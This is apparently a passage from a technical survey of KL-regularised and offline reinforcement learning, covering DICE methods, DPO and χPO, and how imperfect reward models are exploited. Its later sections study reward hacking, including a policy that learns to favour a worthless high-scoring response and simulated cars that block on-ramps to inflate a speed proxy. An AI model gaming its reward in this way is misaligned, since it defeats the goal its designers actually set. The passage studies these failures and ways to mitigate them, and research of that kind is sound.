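$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\nu]+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\omega_D}\left[\exp(e_\nu/\beta)\right].$$

*Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (2020) derives this dual at β = 1 and identifies it as the objective of an older algorithm, REPS. The dual contains only averages over starting states and over the logged data, so evaluating it doesn't require running a new policy.

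In the workshop, only the difference between the two values of $\nu$ matters, so let $\nu$ be 0 when the machine is up. The best value for the down state is then −1.43. A fast day loses 0.57 of its reward of 2, since it leads to the down state half the time and the discount is 0.8. A repair day gains 1.43 for leaving the down state. The rewards alone would give exponents of 1 for slow, 2 for fast and 0 for repair. With $\nu$ included, the exponents are 1, 1.43 and 1.43, and reweighting the log with them gives exactly the last row of the table.

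DICE methods (the letters stand for "distribution correction estimation") estimate the ratio $w=\omega/\omega_D$, the factor by which to reweight each record. An early one, *DualDICE* (2019), uses the ratio to evaluate a given policy. It fits an auxiliary value function with all rewards set to zero, and the amount by which that function violates its Bellman equation turns out to equal the ratio. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *OptiDICE*, went from evaluating policies to finding the best one. They allow any f-divergence as the penalty, and for a suitable convex $f$ the ratio is

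$$w(s,a)=\max\left(0,(f')^{-1}(e_\nu(s,a)/\beta)\right).$$

OptiDICE has the advantage of never having to estimate the value of an action missing from the data. Ordinary value-based methods do, and because they pick the actions with the highest estimates, they tend to pick actions whose values are overestimated. These errors then feed into the estimates for earlier states. Lee and colleagues collected 50 episodes in a four-room maze with a policy that was half optimal and half random, and used OptiDICE to recover a near-optimal policy from them. On standard offline benchmarks, OptiDICE was competitive with the best methods of its time.

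### One observed next state

The dual contains the exponential of an average of $\nu(s')$ over next states. A dataset normally has only one next state for each record. Using $\nu(s')$ for that state in place of the average, then averaging over records, gives the average of the exponential, which is larger than the exponential of the average whenever transitions are random. Lee and colleagues prove that the resulting objective is an upper bound on the correct one, and equals it if the environment is deterministic.

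With KL, the shortcut solves a different problem, in which $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]$ is replaced by $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\gamma\nu(s')/\beta)]$. This is the optimistic average that made the gamble look attractive in the section on maximum-entropy control, and more data doesn't remove the error it causes. In the workshop, the shortcut's minimum is 1.338 instead of 1.272. In its reweighted log, the machine runs fast on 66% of up days and breaks down after 29% of fast days, when it actually breaks down after half of them.

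There are two ways to keep the next state $s'$ out of the curved function. One is to give the ratio $w$ its own network, but training then becomes a minimax problem over two networks and is less stable. The other is to fit a function $Q(s,a)$ to the average of $r+\gamma\nu(s')$ first, and apply the exponential afterwards.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study methods of the second kind. These methods also leave out the part of the gradient that comes from the next state's Lagrange multiplier, a shortcut borrowed from deep Q-learning, and they do considerably better than OptiDICE on large problems. Kim and colleagues show that the shortcut changes the problem, because the multipliers no longer enforce the flow condition. In the version they analyse, the learned ratio is $\pi/\pi_D$, where $\pi_D$ is the policy that generated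 the data. This ratio corrects the action probabilities in each state, so the method matches actions but not the time spent in states.

The ratio of action probabilities is good enough for choosing actions, but not for checking whether a policy stays within a limit. Suppose the operator may spend at most 18% of the time on repairs. The best policy above spends 19.5%. Repair is the only action when the machine is down, so the ratio there is 1. The estimate is therefore 16.7%, the same as in the log, and the policy wrongly appears to meet the limit. Kim and colleagues found that a constrained agent built this way failed completely to respect its limits. They fixed it by solving a second problem for the missing ratio of state occupancies, which is 1.17 for the down state in this example.

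They also suggest why the incorrect version performs so well. OptiDICE can assign a ratio of zero to every action in a recorded state, which leaves no data for learning how to act there. A correction to action probabilities always leaves at least one action with a nonzero ratio in every state.

### Luck in the log

A simpler approach to offline learning works without value estimates or penalties. Decision Transformer, the best-known example, learns to predict the next action from the state and the return earned over the rest of the run. To use it, one specifies a high return and takes the action it predicts.

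This method conditions on success, so it has the same fault as the gamble's posterior. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that appear equally often in the log. The first always earns 1. The second earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third also loses on average. Of the recorded runs that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the first action and one third took the second and won. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, even with infinite data and a perfect model.

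Paster and colleagues prove that the method reliably produces a requested outcome if and only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. Returns meet this condition in deterministic environments. Most benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem for some time.

Their own method, ESPER, groups the recorded runs so that a run's group doesn't help predict what the environment does next. One network assigns the groups and a second uses them to predict what happens next, while the first is trained to make the groups useless for that prediction. ESPER then labels each run with its group's average return instead of the run's own return. In the betting example, a group might hold all the runs that took the same action, lucky or not. The scores below are each method's best average performance, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is a value-based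 method designed to underestimate the value of unfamiliar actions.

| Task | Conditioning on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a number puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to be random, so the gaps are weak evidence of how often the problem matters elsewhere. But CQL solves the gambling task completely, which suggests that the conditioning causes the problem, not the data.

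### An overconfident reference policy

Fixed data can also enter through the reference policy. A robot's designers might fit a policy to a few expert demonstrations, then let the robot practise with a KL penalty for departing from that policy. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that this method can fail badly in states the expert never visited.

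The fitted policy is usually a bell curve over actions, with a neural network supplying its centre $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. Away from the demonstrations the policy has no idea what to do, so its curve ought to be wide. Rudner and colleagues observed the opposite. Fitting by maximum likelihood rewards the network only for describing the demonstrations, and elsewhere the variance collapsed to nearly zero. For an agent with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

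$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12.$$

Take an agent with σ = 0.5 whose centre is 0.5 away from the reference's. The last column gives the slope of $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at the agent's centre, which goes straight into the gradient:

| Reference's standard deviation | KL | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 97 | 200 |
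| 0.005 | 9,995 | 20,000 |

Both grow as $1/\sigma_0^2$, so the penalty is largest where the reference is based on the least data. Training became slow and unstable and produced worse policies. An entropy bonus has no such term, because a uniform reference is flat.

A minimum on $\sigma_0$ stops the explosion, but the reference still pulls the agent towards a centre that is little more than a guess. This matters even with perfect optimisation, because an overconfident reference hardly lets the exact target respond to reward. If the value of an action rises steadily by 1 per unit and β = 1, tilting a bell curve moves its centre by $\sigma_0^2$, which is 0.25 for the widest reference in the table and 0.0025 for the middle one. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows with distance from the data. Agents trained with it did substantially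 better than earlier methods on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

### From comparisons to a policy

For language models, the fixed data usually consist of comparisons. A person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a reward and

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\sigma(r(a)-r(b)),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

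The two-stage method first fits a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, then trains the language model on that reward with a KL penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does both at once. Solving the formula for the tilted optimum for the reward gives

$$r(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}+\beta\log Z.$$

$Z$ is hopeless to compute for text, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference $r(a)-r(b)$. One can therefore write the likelihood of the comparisons directly in terms of a policy, and maximise

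$$\sum\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_-)}\right),$$

where $a_+$ is the preferred response in each pair and $a_-$ the other. There is no separate reward model and no sampling during training. For the three options with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the third beats the second in 73% of comparisons, which is σ(1). With enough comparisons of all three at β = 1, DPO arrives at (0.215, 0.467, 0.318), the tilted optimum.

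DPO and the two-stage method maximise the same likelihood if every reward function the reward model can express corresponds to a policy the language model can express, and vice versa. If that likelihood has only one maximum and the second stage reaches its optimum, the two methods produce the same policy, even if the comparisons are meaningless. That policy is the intended target only if people's preferences also follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are many comparisons, covering the responses that matter. When one of these conditions fails, the methods sometimes produce the same wrong policy and sometimes produce different policies.

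### Preferences that no reward explains

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Reward differences add up to zero round any loop, so no rewards can reproduce these preferences. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three the same reward. Both methods then leave the reference unchanged, so they agree but learn nothing from the comparisons. Ranking the three predicts at best 57% of choices, while predicting the majority choice for each pair would be right 70% of the time.

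*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the loop error, which it calls "triangle-curl", from the errors caused by a limited network and a limited sample. The triangle-curl is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. A larger network can make the network error as small as one likes, but under some boundedness assumptions no network that scores responses one at a time can remove the triangle-curl. The paper suggests estimating the triangle-curl from data as a check, but there is no practical tool for this yet.

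Its theorems exclude preferences that are certain, and in these cases DPO and the two-stage method give different results. If everyone prefers one response to another, the reward difference that fits best is infinite. DPO then pushes the odds between the two responses to infinity at any β, so the KL penalty has no effect. A 99.9% preference is nearly as bad, because its log-odds are 6.9, and at β = 0.1 the odds change by a factor of $e^{69}$. Azar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023. It applies widely because in most datasets only one person judges each pair, and only once, so the observed preference is 100%.

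A separate reward model often avoids unbounded rewards because it has to fit many comparisons at once and does so imperfectly. If its largest reward gap is 3, then at β = 1 the odds between any two responses differ from the reference policy's by a factor of at most about 20. Azar and colleagues proposed replacing the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning. That probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference.

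### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose people compare only the first and second of the three options. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of those two probabilities, which should be 2.17 in favour of the second. The loss is the same whether the third option has a probability of 0.1 or 0.99. At 0.99, both compared options are much less likely than under the reference, including the one people preferred.

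The two-stage method also relies on a guess about the third option's reward. But its second stage samples from the model as it trains and computes the KL penalty on those samples, so if the guess is within reasonable bounds, the penalty limits how much probability the option can gain. Song and colleagues made this argument precise in 2024 by proving that DPO needs data covering every response the policy might give, while a method that samples from the model during training can work with less coverage.

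Sampling new responses from the model and asking people to compare them helps more, since it also improves the data. If the reference gives a response once in a thousand times and a half-trained model gives it once in ten, the next round of comparisons will contain about a hundred times as many examples of it as a round sampled from the reference. New judgments cost money, so much training still uses comparisons collected beforehand.

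### Policies that can't express the reward

The equivalence also fails if the language model is less flexible than the reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then reverse the order of people's preferences, lower the reward, and depend heavily on which pairs are in the data.

All three effects appear in a small example. Three responses have true rewards 0, 2 and 1, and the reference is uniform. The policy has a single parameter θ, and each response is $e^\theta$ times as likely as the one before it, so the policy can favour the first or last response but never the middle one. Both methods have unlimited comparisons and use β = 1, and the two-stage method uses an unrestricted reward model.

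| Method | Share of comparisons between second and third | θ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| Two-stage | Any | 0.33 | 1.09 |
| DPO | One third | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| DPO | 90% | −0.60 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the rest of the comparisons are split evenly between the other two pairs. DPO mostly sees that the second response beats the third, and the only way it can express this is to favour the beginning of the list. It ends up giving the worst response 54% of the time. The reward model learns the correct rewards from either dataset, and the second stage then finds the best θ for them. (DPO earns slightly more reward in the third row because it has moved further from the reference. Its penalised score is lower.)

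Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss to absorb what the policy cannot express, which brings the result closer to the two-stage solution. They report improvements on small problems like this one and on language models. It is hard to say how much of the gap in practice comes from this cause. A large language model can express a great deal, but its parameters don't move freely in a short training run.

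### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

A better fit to the data would help in all of these cases, but Huang and colleagues, whose measure of coverage appeared in the first section, argue that the penalty itself is at fault. Suppose the reference gives a response with probability 0.001 and a policy always gives it. The policy's KL from the reference is log 1,000, or about 6.9, while its coverage coefficient $C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$ is 1,000. This coefficient equals $\sum_a\pi(a)^2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence.

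Coverage matters because it limits how far a reward model can mislead a policy. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's own responses, which is roughly what training on them controls. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|\hat r-r|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\hat r-r|\right]\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}.$$

(Huang and colleagues state this for differences between two responses, since comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward.) For a policy that always gives one response, the bound is exact in the worst case. With ε = 0.1:

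| Reference probability of the response | KL | Coverage | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

From the second row to the third, the KL penalty doubles while the possible error grows more than thirtyfold. A small β therefore can't prevent the policy from exploiting errors on rare responses, and a β large enough to prevent this also restricts the policy on all other responses.

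A penalty proportional to coverage doesn't have this weakness. The possible error, $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, exceeds the penalty, $\beta C^\pi$, by at most $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$, a small amount that is the same for every policy. This is a form of pessimism, which means judging each policy by the worst that the data allow. A pessimistic learner needs enough data to cover the policy it is meant to match, a condition called single-policy concentrability. A learner without pessimism generally needs coverage of every policy it might consider, because error can make a single poorly covered policy look best.

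### A one-line change to DPO

The algorithm that Huang and colleagues built on this idea, χPO, replaces the logarithm in the DPO objective. Where DPO has $\log z$, with $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, χPO has

$$z+\log z.$$

The new term $z$ comes from a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm stays because a pure chi-squared penalty can push a probability to exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy. Even a small multiple of the logarithm would prevent this. χPO also clips extreme values. Under KL alone, the optimal policy can make a response up to $\exp(R/\beta)$ times as likely as in the reference, where $R$ is the range of the reward. With the extra term, the limit is around $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 11 instead of 22,026.

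An example adapted from the paper shows the effect. There are four responses and ten comparisons, and by bad luck two rare responses never appear among them. The fitted reward model has those two the wrong way round. At β = 0.1 the optimal policies are:

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.724 |
| Excellent, rare | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | 0.002 |
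| Bad, rare | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.937 | 0.259 |
| Bad, common | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | under 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

No method could have found the excellent response from these data, but a method could have found the decent one. DPO instead cuts the decent response's probability to an eighth of its original value. Practitioners have seen DPO lower the probability of responses that people preferred, and Huang and colleagues point out that this is one way it can happen. A larger β would fix the problem in this small example, bringing DPO's true reward to about 0.34 at β = 0.5. But Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which no β works, and they show that adding an imitation term to DPO, as several groups had proposed, doesn't solve the problem either.

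The guarantee for χPO covers every policy π that one might want to match. With $n$ comparisons, χPO's true reward falls short of π's by at most a multiple of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. Matching a policy with a coverage coefficient of 1,000 takes 500 times as many comparisons as matching one with a coefficient of 2. The conditions are a good deal less convenient than the one-line change. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons must be between samples from the reference, and the policy class must contain the optimum of the new objective. The hidden multiple grows exponentially with the range of the reward. And the best β depends on $C^\pi$, which nobody knows beforehand; with a β chosen in ignorance of it, $C^\pi$ moves outside the square root.

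Without the Bradley–Terry model, no algorithm can achieve the guarantee. Huang and colleagues construct two sets of preferences, possibly with loops, that the available comparisons don't distinguish. Judging the best policy in this setting requires knowing how it compares with its rivals, so data that covers only the best policy isn't enough.

They tested χPO on summarising forum posts, with a language model of 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's summary to a baseline, with standard errors over three runs:

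| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

In the usual setting, shown in the first row, there is no clear difference between the methods. χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to a bad choice of β, which is useful because people rarely know the right β in advance. But rows with equal β don't compare penalties of equal strength. χPO adds a second penalty to the full KL penalty, so it is always more conservative. When each method is used at its best setting, the gap is much smaller, at 56.5% against 55.8%.

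### What KL can still guarantee

Pessimism can also come from correcting the estimated preferences instead of from the penalty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this within the DPO framework. For each pair of responses, the correction equals the drop in log-odds that two extra losses would cause. A response that won 3 of 4 comparisons has log-odds of 1.10, which two more losses would cut to 0, while one that won 300 of 400 would still have 1.08. The correction is therefore larger for responses with few comparisons, and the paper obtains a bound that depends only on the coverage of the policy to be matched. Unlike χPO, the method can be used without knowing which policy produced the data. However, the correction relies on counting comparisons for each prompt and pair of responses, and with free text hardly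 any pair occurs twice.

KL also looks better if the penalised score is the real goal, and not just a means to high reward. By the single-choice identity, a policy trained on a slightly wrong reward falls short of the best penalised score by β times its KL from the target. For small errors this is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\hat r-r)}{2\beta}.$$

The shortfall depends on the square of the error. At β = 1, it is about 0.001 if the reward model overestimates the third option's reward by 0.1, and about 0.00001 if the overestimate is 0.01. Statistical errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so the shortfall shrinks as $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ in the guarantee for χPO.

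This fast rate requires errors, measured on the target's own responses, to be small compared with β. The data therefore have to cover the target, whose probabilities can exceed the reference's by up to a factor of $\exp(R/\beta)$. With $R=1$, this factor is at most 2.7 at β = 1, and ordinary data are enough. At β = 0.1 it can reach 22,026. Someone who wants the highest true reward has to lower β as data accumulate, and then faces the problem that Huang and colleagues describe. That problem may never arise if the goal is a model that stays near its reference and shifts only somewhat towards what people prefer, because β can then stay fixed.

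## Imperfect reward models

The single-choice identity holds for any reward. If the reward model is wrong, maximising its reward with a KL penalty still matches a tilted target, but the target is wrong, and a better optimiser matches it more closely.

Suppose the reference gives a worthless response once in a million samples. Nothing like it was in the reward model's training data, and the reward model scores it 20. Every other response is worth 2 and is correctly scored 2. In the target, the odds of the worthless response against all the others are $10^{-6}\times e^{18/\beta}$. At β = 1 the odds are about 66 to 1, so the worthless response has about 98.5% of the target's probability. At β = 2 it has 0.8%. Whoever sets β normally doesn't know the size of the error or the probability of the response, so they can't tell whether the worthless response will dominate the target.

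The table shows a policy moving from the reference to the target at β = 1. The worthless response has a true reward of 0.

| Share of worthless response | Proxy reward | KL from reference | Penalised proxy reward | KL from target | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.20 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 3.80 | 1.06 | 2.74 | 3.46 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 11.00 | 6.21 | 4.79 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
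| 98.5% (the target) | 19.73 | 13.53 | 6.20 | 0 | 0.03 |

The penalised reward and the KL from the target add up to 6.20 in every row, as the identity implies. The penalised reward, which training maximises, rises from each row to the next.

If the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error $e$, the target is the correct target multiplied by $\exp(e/\beta)$ and rescaled. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the proxy as a weighted average of true quality and a spurious feature, and calls the result Goodhart amplification, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if true quality has weight 0.6 and the spurious feature 0.4, a response with quality 1 and none of the spurious feature scores 0.6, while a response with quality 0.4 and a spurious score of 1 scores 0.64. If the reference gives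 them equal probability, the worse response is 1.5 times as likely as the better one under the target at β = 0.1, and 55 times as likely at β = 0.01. A small β also narrows the target when rewards are correct, but that target favours the better response.

### Correcting the reward

Limiting the KL reduces the damage but does not remove the error. In the table, the best policy under a limit of 1.06 still gives the worthless response a tenth of the time. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection in general terms and recommends correcting the reward instead. It also notes that some recent large training runs on reasoning problems used no KL penalty. One of them used rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit in this way than a learned model of what people like.

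*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a correction for a reward model that reports how unsure it is. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The corrected reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(-r/\beta)\right],$$

where the average runs over the rewards that the model considers plausible for that response. This is the optimistic formula from K-learning with the signs reversed, so it penalises uncertainty where K-learning rewards it. If the plausible rewards follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the corrected reward is $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$. At β = 1, a standard deviation of 6 lowers the worthless response's score from 20 to 2, which makes it as rare as before. A standard deviation of 4 lowers it to 12, which leaves it with 2% of the target. The correction does nothing about a reward model that is confidently wrong.

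### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty reliably keeps a flawed reward useful. It writes the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The answer depends on how often the reference produces extreme errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Power laws meet this condition, unlike normal distributions, which have light tails.

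Kwa and colleagues first show that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL from the reference. If the true value has a light tail, its average can hardly rise when the KL is so small, so almost all of the gain in proxy reward is error. They call this outcome, in which the policy is no more useful than the reference, catastrophic Goodhart.

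To prove it, they choose a threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, multiplying the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by the same factor. This raises the average score by at least about $c$. The KL is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of that factor. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL goes to zero as the threshold rises. A language model can produce any distribution over responses one token at a time, so it can produce this one.

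The table works this out for $c=10$ and two tails, a power law and an exponential:

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL, tail $t^{-3}$ | Chi-squared, tail $t^{-3}$ | KL, tail $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, which counts as light, the same gain always has a KL of about 10. With the power law, the KL goes to zero while chi-squared grows without bound. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, a family that includes $\log(1+\chi^2)$. The paper proves that limiting this divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. The limit also kept proxy and true reward closer together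 than KL did in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model.

Catastrophic Goodhart falls outside the conditions of the identity because a heavy upper tail in the reward makes the partition function infinite at every β, so no target distribution exists. The worthless response with a score of 20 is a milder case, in which the target exists but is bad.

### Light-tailed errors

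If the error $X$ and the true value $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. The printed theorem omits independence, but they state in their discussion that it is required. When the partition function is finite at every $\beta$, this result follows from the formula for the target. The weight $\exp((V+X)/\beta)$ splits into $\exp(V/\beta)$ times $\exp(X/\beta)$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of $V$, which is the same as if there were no error.

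For example, let the true value $V$ and the error $X$ be independent and normally distributed under the reference, with mean 0 and variances 1 and 3. At β = 0.5, the target has an average true value of 2 and an average error of 6. Three quarters of the increase in reward is error, but the true value still rises, and halving β would double its average. The target's KL divergence from the reference is 8, whereas a perfect reward would give the same average true value with a KL of 2.

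It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, so the proxy is unbiased. The true value is normally distributed with variance 1, and the error has variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1 and is otherwise zero. The highest scores then come from mediocre responses with large positive errors. They state that the average true value goes to 0 as one selects for ever higher scores, but direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the better of the mediocre responses still have an advantage. Either way the average stays finite, as it also does under the tilted target as β shrinks.

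### Measuring the tails

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. The scores that Starling gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly like a bell curve, as did the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

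A sample of 16,000 responses would miss a one-in-a-million response 98% of the time, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward at a KL of 13, a very small gain for so much divergence. They note that a stronger search might find sequences that exploit the reward model more effectively.

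A language model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded and can't strictly have a heavy tail. The theorem therefore applies only approximately, when scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Clipping the reward prevents the catastrophe, but creates a new error if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as a trader's profits are. Even with a heavy-tailed proxy, training may not find the policies with tiny KL. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL would more likely both grow. They consider independent errors unlikely in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why fine-tuning on imperfect rewards has worked.

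### Correlated proxies

A designer usually chooses a proxy because it tracks the real goal in ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by defining a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

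One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars try to improve the flow. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The optimised cars block the on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the highway but keeps the cars on the ramps from ever reaching their destinations.

Let κ be the correlation, and let $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\hat R$ be the changes in true and proxy reward relative to the base policy, each in units of its standard deviation under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

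$$\Delta R\ge\frac1\kappa\left(\Delta\hat R-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(\omega_\pi,\omega_{\text{base}})}\right),$$

where ω is the occupancy of states and actions. Subtract κ times the true reward from the proxy, after scaling both to unit variance, and what remains has variance $1-\kappa^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square root is the most that a change of policy can raise the average of this remainder. The argument resembles the one for coverage in the section on fixed data.

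A high correlation offers less protection than it seems to. If, in the example of the worthless response, the other responses' true rewards have a variance of 1 and the proxy scores them all correctly, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.9998. A policy that gives the worthless response 98.5% of the time has a chi-squared of about 970,000, so the square-root term in the bound is 19.7, which exceeds the proxy gain of 17.7. The bound therefore allows a true loss of up to 1.97, and the policy's actual loss equals that limit.

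Maximising the right-hand side therefore means maximising the proxy minus a penalty on the square root of chi-squared. If the right-hand side is above zero, the policy is better than the base policy under the true reward. But calculating the right weight for the penalty requires knowing κ, which depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct, for every κ strictly between 0 and 1, a problem in which a better policy exists but the right-hand side is never above zero.

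### Small changes that add up

The bound concerns occupancies, whereas the usual penalty compares action probabilities state by state. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and each day has a 1% chance of leaving it permanently for a bad one. With a discount of 0.99, it spends 50% of its discounted time in the good state. If it doubles the chance of leaving to 2%, this falls to 34%, although its average action KL per step is only 0.0013. If the chances are instead 0.1% and 0.2% and the discount is 0.999, the share of time in the good state falls by about as much, but the action KL is ten times smaller.

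Laidlaw and colleagues use a problem of this kind to prove that almost no penalty on actions can guarantee an improvement. For any correlation below 1 and any penalty in a broad class, they can build a case where a policy scores better on the penalised proxy but worse on the true reward. The same effect appears in their more realistic glucose simulator, where a policy that gave patients slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step took their glucose far outside the healthy range.

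They compared the penalties in five environments, estimating occupancy ratios with a classifier as in adversarial imitation. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
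| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

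Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, penalties on actions did little more than that, while penalties on occupancy clearly improved on the base policy. Penalising the occupancy of states and actions together worked better than penalising actions alone in all four environments where the two differ. Penalising the occupancy of states alone was less reliable. In the traffic environment, the chi-squared version did worse than either penalty on actions, and the results of the KL version varied enormously between runs.

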